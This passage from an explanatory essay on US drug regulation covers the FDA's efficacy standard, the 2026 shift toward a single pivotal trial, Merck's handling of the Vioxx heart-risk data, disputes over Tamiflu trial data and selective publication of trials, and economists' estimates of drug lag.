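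The FDA had difficulty removing the unsupported drugs. Courts blocked some of its first attempts, and it might have had to hold a formal hearing for every drug. In 1970 it issued rules that defined a well-controlled study and required companies to submit positive results from at least two clinical studies to get a hearing. By the end of 1971 it had turned down dozens of hearing requests and granted none.

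Hynson, Westcott and Dunning challenged the FDA over Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The FDA had told the company at the outset that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but let it sell the drug from 1952 because the law then required only that drugs be safe. The expert panel later rated Lutrexin "possibly effective" and found the supporting evidence inadequate. The FDA withdrew approval of the drug without a hearing.

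An appeals court ruled for the company in 1972. Judge Russell noted that no qualified expert had called Lutrexin ineffective and that the FDA's former medical director had described the company's studies as well controlled. In his view, the FDA's criticisms of those studies were matters to consider at a hearing, not grounds for refusing one.

The Supreme Court agreed that Hynson should have a hearing, but it upheld the FDA's general approach. The manufacturer carries the burden of showing substantial evidence, and the FDA may withdraw a drug without a hearing if the company offers no studies of the required kind. The justices warned that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". They also thought that automatic hearings would prevent the FDA from clearing the backlog. A typical application filled about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high.

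After *Hynson*, the FDA could remove a drug without proving that it did not work. But eleven years after the amendments passed, the company was still entitled to contest the withdrawal of Lutrexin, which shows how slowly a new burden of proof can affect products already on sale.

### A drug application today

The 1962 law shifted the burden of proof to the sponsor but left the sponsor in charge of producing the evidence. The table shows who controls each step of a drug application today.

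| Step | Who does the work | Who can stop the drug at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test in people | The sponsor submits animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan | The FDA, or the ethics board that reviews the trial |
| Clinical trials | The sponsor designs the trials, pays for them and runs them, often through contractors | The sponsor, or the FDA by ordering a halt |
| Application to sell | The sponsor submits trial reports and data on individual patients | The FDA, by refusing to accept an incomplete application |
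| Reanalysis and inspection | FDA staff | Nobody yet, but the findings inform the decision |
| Advisory committee, if the FDA calls one | Outside experts | Nobody, because the committee only advises |
| Decision | The FDA | The FDA |
| Duties after approval | The sponsor reports side effects and carries out any further studies the FDA requires | The FDA, by withdrawing approval, or the sponsor, by ending sales |

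A sponsor still does not need the FDA's explicit approval to begin testing a drug in people. It may start 30 days after the FDA receives its plan unless the agency objects, although an ethics board must also approve the trial. Phase 1 trials are usually used to find safe doses in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test the drug in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials in several hundred to several thousand. The pivotal trials, on which approval mainly depends, are usually in phase 3.

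FDA staff discuss the design of these trials with the sponsor. In the years after 1962 they mostly avoided this, because officials feared that helping to plan a trial would make it harder to judge the results neutrally. The agency later decided that badly designed trials wasted money and delayed useful drugs. It now advises sponsors to discuss their plans for proving effectiveness by the end of phase 2. These discussions narrow the information gap, but a reviewer who has agreed to a design may find it awkward to criticise it afterwards.

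The sponsor's application includes the records of individual patients as well as the averages, so FDA statisticians can repeat the sponsor's calculations and try different assumptions. Suppose 100 patients in a trial take the drug and another 100 take a placebo. Twenty patients on the drug drop out because of side effects, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve. On the placebo, nobody drops out and 50 improve. If the sponsor counts only patients who finished, the improvement rate is 60% on the drug and 50% on the placebo. If the FDA counts the dropouts as failures, the drug's rate falls to 48%, which is lower than the placebo's.

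Inspectors may also visit trial sites to compare the submitted data with the original records. These checks are far more thorough than reading a company's summary, but they cannot recover measurements the sponsor never took. They also depend on the sponsor handing over the data it has.

In difficult cases, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency began using these committees systematically after 1962. It often follows their advice but does not have to. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The sponsor can fix them and apply again, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. After approval, the sponsor must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them.

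### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease or a similar drug. The exception became common, and by 2020 more than half of that year's 49 new medicines had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

In 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a separate route for treatments tailored to very few patients, for whom randomised trials may be impossible. It relies on evidence that the treatment reaches the known biological cause of a disease and that patients improve compared with the usual course of the illness. The agency published draft guidance in February 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

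The same month, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced a broader change, under which the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and argued that biologists now understand drugs well enough that trials need less repetition.

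Prasad and Makary acknowledged that a second trial guards against luck. A drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. To provide the same protection as a second trial, confirmatory evidence would have to expose about 39 of every 40 worthless drugs that passed the first. In Bates and colleagues' example of bluffing, a company spends $50 million testing a worthless drug, with $10 billion at stake. On average, it would lose money under a two-trial rule and gain about $200 million under a one-trial rule. Confirmatory evidence would reduce that gain by an amount that depends on how reliably it exposes worthless drugs.

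Prasad and Makary replied to critics that even several trials can mislead if they share a flaw, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. They expected reviewers to examine a single trial more carefully than they would examine two, and said the FDA could still demand a second when a drug's mechanism was unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome. Their reply is a good argument for better trials, but a second trial by different investigators can reveal flaws that reviewers miss in the first.

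Lawyers disagreed about whether the FDA could, on its own, lower the number of trials required for drug approval. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Eva Temkin of Arnold & Porter said the law might allow it. Patricia Zettler of Ohio State University pointed out that critics already thought the agency accepted single trials too often. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

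In June, the FDA set out the details in its draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company could combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from controlled trials of related drugs or diseases. Or it could combine early-phase evidence with one "highly persuasive" trial, typically a large, well-run study of an outcome such as death or irreversible illness. The FDA might ask for a stricter statistical threshold when it had little reason to expect the drug to work, and accept a looser one in some other cases.

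The draft guidance does not change the 1962 burden of proof, since a sponsor must still provide substantial evidence of effectiveness and a drug still cannot be sold without FDA approval. But while sponsors previously had to explain why one trial was enough, under the new default the FDA may have to justify asking for a second, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

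The draft was open for comment until 22 September and does not bind the agency. Neither official who announced the policy still holds his post. Makary resigned in May, and the FDA has had no permanent commissioner since, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

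## What manufacturers kept from reviewers and doctors: rofecoxib and oseltamivir

The FDA sees only the data a drug's sponsor submits, and doctors usually see even less. Unfavorable results can therefore fail to reach the regulator, or reach the regulator but not the doctors who prescribe the drug. Both happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Governments stockpiled large amounts of oseltamivir, the influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu, before independent researchers could read the full trial reports.

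### The VIGOR trial

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib to be gentler on the stomach, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. According to the FDA, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. The label still carried a stomach warning, and Merck ran a large trial called VIGOR in the hope of having the warning removed.

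VIGOR enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and the rest took naproxen, typically for nine months. There was no placebo group. The table gives the main results from Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, an FDA statistician's review of the trial.

| Patients who had at least one | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
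|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed | 56 | 121 |
| Confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed with complications | 16 | 37 |
| Confirmed serious clotting event, such as a heart attack | 45 | 19 |
| Serious adverse event of any kind | 378 | 315 |
| Death | 22 | 15 |

As Merck had hoped, rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, and 21 fewer patients taking it had a complicated stomach event. But 26 more had a serious clotting event, and the two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well. On these figures, it is hard to see why a patient at ordinary risk of stomach problems would choose rofecoxib. However, Li pointed out that the trial used twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, so the risk to patients taking ordinary doses was uncertain.

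An independent safety board, which could see the trial's results while it was running and recommend stopping it, noticed the problem early. By November 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. The board let the trial continue because it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing harm or naproxen was preventing it. According to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), the board's chairman disclosed in February 2000 that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. A few weeks later he signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx for $5,000 a day. He had also pressed a reluctant Merck to analyse the heart problems promptly, so it is unclear whether the money affected his judgement.

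### Three missing heart attacks

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial in November 2000. The article gave heart attacks only as percentages, based on 17 cases with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, but there had been 20 with rofecoxib. The journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors knew about the other three more than four months before publication. The evidence was an internal memo that lawyers suing Merck had obtained by subpoena. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck submitted it.

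The three cases hardly changed the overall relative risk, which rose from 4.25 to 5, but they mattered more for judging which patients were in danger. The article suggested that the extra heart attacks were confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history. Among everyone else, the published data showed 9 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, but the full count was 12 and 4. Even the difference between 12 and 4 could have been due to chance, but it made the article's reassurance to most patients much weaker.

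CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported Merck's reply that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck had agreed on that date with the safety board's chairman only in February 2000, shortly before the trial ended. The cut-off for stomach problems was a month later, so Merck counted the drug's main benefit for longer than its main harm.

Merck also argued that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle this. But to explain 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and only 4 on naproxen, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, more than aspirin had been shown to prevent. Later observational studies estimated a reduction of around 14%. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that there had been very little evidence for the theory.

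### What the FDA knew and what doctors heard

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and learned of the three additional heart attacks that October, before the article came out. Li found "clear evidence" that rofecoxib at this dose carried a higher risk of serious heart and circulatory problems than naproxen. In February 2001 the FDA put the full data on its website, and its advisory committee voted that doctors should be told about the risk.

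Outside experts could now check Merck's interpretation, and the cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol did so (Mukherjee 2001). They calculated that 0.74% of VIGOR's rofecoxib patients had a heart attack each year, compared with 0.52% of people taking a placebo in other trials. This was weak evidence, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis and people with that condition have more heart disease than most, but it was a good reason to run a proper test.

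The label did not change until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the trial results. A statement to the Senate Finance Committee accused the FDA of letting Merck manipulate it. Part of the trouble was that the FDA needed the manufacturer's agreement to change the label, as the Democratic congressman Waxman (2005) explained in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*. The FDA's main alternative was to try to take the drug off the market.

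The FDA's first draft of the label, in October 2001, put the fivefold increase in heart attacks in the "warnings" section. Merck resisted for about six months. The final label moved the risk to the less prominent "precautions" section and stated that its significance was unknown. The FDA also gave up a graph that showed the risk growing over time. But it refused to include a reassuring analysis of Merck's early trials, which it thought were too small and too different from one another to combine.

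Merck had been showing doctors figures from those early trials since April 2000. Its sales force of more than 3,000 carried a "Cardiovascular Card", on which patients taking rofecoxib appeared 8 times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients taking other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR. The day after the advisory committee's vote, Merck told its representatives not to bring up VIGOR. If a doctor asked about it, they were to say they could not discuss it because it was not in the label, although federal rules allowed them to discuss such safety evidence.

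Waxman wrote his memo for fellow Democrats, and he had no comparable documents from other companies, so the memo does not show whether Merck behaved worse than its competitors. But the instructions come from Merck's own bulletins. Doctors wrote most of the more than 100 million American prescriptions for Vioxx after the VIGOR results had raised concern about the drug's safety.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

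VIGOR's results reached the FDA within months, but Merck was much slower to submit its analysis of deaths in two other trials, which tested whether rofecoxib could treat or prevent Alzheimer's disease. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used company documents disclosed in lawsuits to compare what Merck's statisticians found with what Merck sent the FDA three months later.

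| Trial | Deaths in Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | Deaths in its report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Alzheimer's disease | 13 with rofecoxib, 3 with placebo | 14 with rofecoxib, 8 with placebo |
| Patients with mild memory or thinking problems | 21 with rofecoxib, 9 with placebo | 15 with rofecoxib, 9 with placebo |
| Both trials | 34 with rofecoxib, 12 with placebo | 29 with rofecoxib, 17 with placebo |

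Each group had a little over 1,000 patients. Merck's internal analysis found that patients assigned to rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The report to the FDA concluded that the deaths did not point to any specific increase in risk.

The figures differ because Merck counted deaths over different periods. Its internal analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, which keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop taking their pills. In its report to the FDA on the second trial, Merck left out deaths that occurred more than two weeks after a patient stopped treatment. Suppose ten people stop taking a drug because of chest pain, and three die of heart attacks a month later. An intention-to-treat analysis would include those three deaths, but an on-treatment analysis would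 leave them out. For the first trial, Merck added deaths from the three months after the trial ended, when five more placebo patients and one more rofecoxib patient died. There can be good reasons for either method, but Merck used a different one for each trial, and both made the gap in deaths between the groups look smaller.

An FDA reviewer was still suspicious, and in December 2001 the agency asked Merck whether the second trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the extra deaths and thought it right to continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and probably due to chance. It had not told the ethics committees, and the trial had no safety board. The trial ran until 2003, the year Merck finally sent the FDA the intention-to-treat data. During the extension, 20 more patients died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. The April 2002 label described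 two of Merck's Alzheimer's trials as showing no increase in heart problems. At that time, the FDA had not seen the company's own finding that deaths had tripled.

Kronmal saw the documents through his work for a lawyer suing Merck. According to American Medical News (2008), Merck said the paper's charges were "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete data on deaths. The disagreement is partly about whether handing over the data is enough when the company withholds a more worrying analysis it has already done. The FDA could have withdrawn Vioxx at any time, but that power was of little use against a danger that appeared mainly in an analysis the agency had not received.

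The table sets out when each party learned of the main findings.

| Finding | Merck | FDA | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heart attacks in VIGOR | March 2000 | June 2000 | Merck's press release in March 2000, which credited naproxen; the label in April 2002 |
| Three further heart attacks | July 2000 at the latest | October 2000 | The FDA's website in February 2001; never in the original article |
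| Deaths about three times as frequent in the Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | 2003 | Raw counts in articles from 2004 and 2005; the full comparison in 2008 |

### The withdrawal, and when the danger was visible

The APPROVe trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) prevented growths in the bowel from returning, not to study the heart. About 2,600 people took either 25 mg a day or a placebo. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had serious clotting events, against 26 on placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck took the drug off the market on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*).

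Merck said Vioxx became dangerous only after 18 months of use. This claim was worth a great deal of money to the company because many plaintiffs had taken the drug for less time. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the APPROVe article, and the journal's statistical consultant found that the data could not show that shorter use was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

To work out when the danger first became visible, a team led by Ross combined all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials in the order they finished. By December 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about twice the risk of a clotting event or death, but there were so few events that this could have been chance. By June 2001 the estimated increase in risk was 35%, at the edge of statistical significance, and by September 2004 it was 43%. Six of the trials had never been published and became known only through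 lawsuits. They contained 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, MDedge reported.

Another analysis counts only heart attacks and includes trials that compared rofecoxib with other painkillers. By the end of 2000, 52 of about 20,700 patients had had heart attacks, and those on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk. VIGOR accounts for nearly half of these cases, so the result is only partly independent of that trial. The evidence in 2001 was strong enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to study the heart. It is less clear whether it also justified withdrawing the drug, since some patients needed a painkiller that was less likely to harm the stomach.

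Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib vary widely. One is 88,000 American heart attacks, 38,000 of them fatal, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but 10,000 deaths. Researchers calculate such figures by multiplying a risk measured in one group of patients by the number of people who took the drug, so small changes in the assumptions greatly change the totals.

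In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the claims of some 47,000 people, without admitting fault. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to a misbranding offence and paid another $950 million, partly over alleged false statements about the heart safety of Vioxx, according to the Justice Department's *Merck to Pay $950 million for Illegal Marketing*. Together, the payments equal a little over two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level.

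The lawsuits also revealed much of the missing information. The memo about the three heart attacks, the internal analysis of the Alzheimer's trials and the six unpublished trials all came out because courts could make Merck hand over documents, but by then the drug was already off the market.

### Oseltamivir

Oseltamivir did not harm nearly as many patients as rofecoxib. The dispute is about whether its benefits justify what governments spent on it. Roche's trials showed that it shortened influenza by about a day, but governments stockpiled it for a pandemic because they hoped it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital.

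Much of the evidence for that came from *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2003), which pooled ten Roche trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by 59%. Only two of the ten had appeared in journals (*Reporting bias in medical research*), so other researchers could not check the rest.

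Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had initially relied on this analysis. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out the problem, and a Cochrane team asked Roche for the data. Roche at first declined, then promised that December to release full clinical study reports. Companies write these documents, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages, to describe a trial's plan, conduct and results to regulators. The material Roche sent was incomplete, and more than two years later Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) described in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* how they had tried and failed to get the rest. Roche released the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the *BMJ*, a British medical journal.

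The FDA had been more sceptical of Tamiflu than the governments that bought it. The drug's label stated that it had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of influenza. Other parts of the American government still recommended and stockpiled it. The United States spent more than $1.3 billion on a reserve of antiviral drugs that included Tamiflu. The United Kingdom spent £424 million on Tamiflu alone, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). It wrote off £74 million of that stock after health bodies failed to keep proper records of how they had stored it.

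The Cochrane team's review of the full reports, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The team detected no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer treated patients reported pneumonia, but the effect was not statistically significant in the trials that used detailed diagnostic forms. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. The drug worked better as prevention, cutting the chance of symptomatic influenza by about half.

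The following year, the *Lancet* published a rival analysis, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson et al., 2015), which found that the drug reduced hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6% and chest infections needing antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9%. A foundation paid for the work with an unrestricted grant from Roche, so the company did not control how the researchers used the money.

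The funding is a reason for care, but the two analyses also counted different patients. Dobson and colleagues' main results covered only patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, while the Cochrane team counted everyone given the drug or a placebo. As *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* explains, patients with similar symptoms but no influenza gained nothing from the drug, so including them lowers the measured benefit. Doctors often prescribe without waiting for a test, which favours the Cochrane approach. The Cochrane team also suspected that oseltamivir affects the antibodies that some of the tests relied on. If so, the confirmed patients in the drug and placebo groups might not be comparable.

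Later work has moved closer to Cochrane's view on hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, which used the reports Roche had released, found no clear reduction in admissions even among about 6,300 people with confirmed infections. The best estimate was a 23% fall, but the data were compatible with anything from a halving to an increase of about a quarter. In 2024 the World Health Organization advised against oseltamivir for mild cases and cautiously recommended it for severe ones. The full reports showed how weak the evidence was, but neither they nor the later work settles whether the stockpiles were a mistake, because Roche's trials mostly enrolled healthy adults and so contain little information about the severe pandemic illness for which governments were preparing.

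### How common selective reporting is

Vioxx and Tamiflu became famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how companies usually behave. Antidepressants are a better test. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) took 74 trials of 12 drugs from the FDA's files and looked for each one in medical journals.

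| The FDA's view of the trial | Number of trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the journal articles would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51% positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The FDA had the full set of trials and could judge the drugs fairly. Overall, the approved drugs did work better than a placebo, but doctors who relied on journals overestimated how much better.

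Bias can also enter before anyone writes up a trial. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 earlier comparisons, found that trials paid for by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other trials to have favourable results and 34% more likely to have favourable conclusions. The company trials were no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how patients were assigned to groups. The reviewers suspected subtler causes, such as comparing the drug with too low a dose of a competitor. Companies may also pick more promising drugs to test, which would not be bias.

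When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the drug's faults, and the company decides what to tell the public. Comparing the two is an unusually direct test of what companies disclose. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, Lurie and colleagues at the FDA (2015) compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and they passed on only 14% of the points the FDA had made. Thirty-two letters called for a new clinical trial, and the companies did not mention 13 of those requests. Seven letters noted a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, which only one company disclosed. Some of the omitted points were minor, and a press release cannot repeat a whole letter, but it is harder to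 find an innocent reason for leaving out a higher death rate.

For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so investors, patients and doctors had to rely on the company's version. In July 2025 the agency published about 200 letters for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new ones soon after sending them. Companies can still ask it to black out trade secrets. If a company plays down a refusal, the public may now be able to compare its announcement with the letter.

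### Registration and release of trial data

The oldest remedy is to make companies announce a trial before they know its results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in a public database from the start. A 2007 American law went further by requiring sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the first phase and to post summary results, usually within a year of finishing. Rules in force since 2017 also require a table of deaths from any cause. The 2007 law also gave the FDA the power to order label changes when new safety information emerges, so it no longer has to bargain for months as it did with Merck.

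Many sponsors ignored the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked about 4,200 trials and found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% and at all for 64%. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government had never imposed one. In Europe, sponsors had posted the required results for half of about 7,300 trials, according to Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*. The rate was 68% for companies and 11% for universities and hospitals. Profit is evidently not the only reason results go unreported, since researchers with nothing to sell also neglect to report them when nobody enforces the rules.

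Reporting of negative trials appears to have improved but remains incomplete. When Turner and other researchers repeated the antidepressant study in 2022 with four newer drugs, they found that companies had accurately published 7 of 15 negative trials, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study.

Summary results would not have exposed everything in the Vioxx case, because a company can choose a flattering method for a summary as well as for an article. Full study reports make that harder. The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's counterpart to the FDA, began publishing them for newly approved drugs in 2016. It suspended most of this publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed only in 2023. The FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments of approved drugs but does not routinely release the companies' full reports. An outside researcher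 who wants to check the FDA's judgement may therefore still have to get the full report from the European agency, from a willing company or through a lawsuit.

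## What independent drug review costs, and how it fails

Rofecoxib harmed people because the FDA approved it and was slow to warn doctors. An agency that can refuse drugs can also do harm by rejecting or delaying good ones. Economists began to estimate this harm about ten years after the 1962 law. Other critics have argued that the FDA gives in too easily to drug companies or politicians.

### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

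An average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much of the fall the 1962 law caused and whether patients were better off without the missing drugs.

Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, relating the number of new drugs to earlier prescription sales, earlier spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He then put later figures into the equation to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. The result was 41 a year, about 25 more than they actually introduced, and he attributed the whole gap to the new law.

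Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless. Peltzman judged usefulness by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four, at only slightly lower relative prices. He estimated that buyers wasted $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year after a typical year's new drugs appeared, while that year's new drugs as a whole gave buyers $43 million of benefit beyond what they paid. Counting effects over the drugs' lifetimes, he estimated the law's net cost at $330 million to $400 million for each year it was in force, comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. These figures leave out any gain in safety.

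The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law. The number of new drugs had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's equation reproduces that fall, however, and predicts a recovery that never came. But 15 years of data are a weak basis for predicting the next eight, especially since the equation doesn't account for how hard new drugs were to find.

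Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed several factors that the equation might not have accounted for. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful without any new law, and better methods of detecting side effects might have made testing more expensive. These factors would have affected Britain too. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971, so Grabowski and colleagues used it as a comparison. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars.

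| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, drug research was about a sixth as productive as in 1960–61 in the United States and about a third as productive in Britain. Since productivity also fell in Britain, something other than American law was evidently making drugs harder to find, and Peltzman was wrong to blame the law for the entire decline. But productivity fell much further in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues estimated, using assumptions chosen to keep the figure low, that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. British companies also sold drugs in America, so the American law probably reduced the British figures as well.

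It is harder to tell whether the missing drugs were any good. The FDA maintained that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman 1977), Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change. Peltzman also checked his results against experts' opinions. The American Medical Association's reviewers doubted 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, either because their effectiveness was unproven or because a cheaper drug seemed as good. They doubted 9 of 94 drugs from 1964–70, about half the earlier share, though the difference could have been due to chance. But California's list of drugs it would pay for on behalf of poor patients included 43% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and only 29% of those from 1964 to 1970.

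The review of older drugs that the FDA commissioned in 1966 is much harder to reconcile with Peltzman's figures. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out, but doctors had kept prescribing them for years. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* recounts how an expert panel in the 1970s passed oral phenylephrine, a decongestant, as effective, though only a few of the fourteen studies it examined had found any benefit. The drug stayed on sale for another 50 years, so in this case the reviewers did no better than the market at identifying an ineffective drug.

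Steady sales are therefore poor evidence that a drug works, and Peltzman's dollar figures depend on them. His finding that the law reduced the number of new drugs is better supported, though the effect was roughly half as large as he estimated.

### Drugs that Britain had first

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the particular drugs on sale in Britain and America between 1962 and 1971, rather than using equations as Peltzman had. He found that the United States lagged well behind Britain and judged that it had lost more than it gained from its caution. An FDA official had told the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA did not regard a drug as known to be safe and effective until it had enough evidence to approve it.

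Two of the disputed drugs were practolol and oxprenolol, heart medicines that some patients with asthma could take when the version sold in America was too dangerous for them. Practolol turned out to be a bad example for the critics, because British doctors found in the mid-1970s that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets. Comparing countries over a decade can show which drugs one of them lacked, but some of the harm from those drugs may take longer to appear.

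The FDA approved no new heart or circulatory drugs from 1968 to 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official could block these drugs, distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. Managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell acknowledged a marked improvement. The head of the FDA's drug bureau also withdrew the agency's earlier denials of a lag.

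Congress gave FDA officials little reason to approve drugs quickly. Alexander Schmidt, the agency's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said it could not find a single hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count. Economic models of regulators assume this kind of uneven blame. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought that the pressure favored approval, and that the industry had vastly more influence on the agency than consumer groups did.

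### How strict the standard should be

The usual standard allows an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Raising that limit lets through more ineffective drugs but turns away fewer effective ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimize total expected harm for 25 of the deadliest diseases. For each disease, they compared the harm of approving an ineffective drug, mainly side effects, with the harm of rejecting an effective one, which is the death and disability it would have prevented. They took the severity of each disease from a national study of illness and death.

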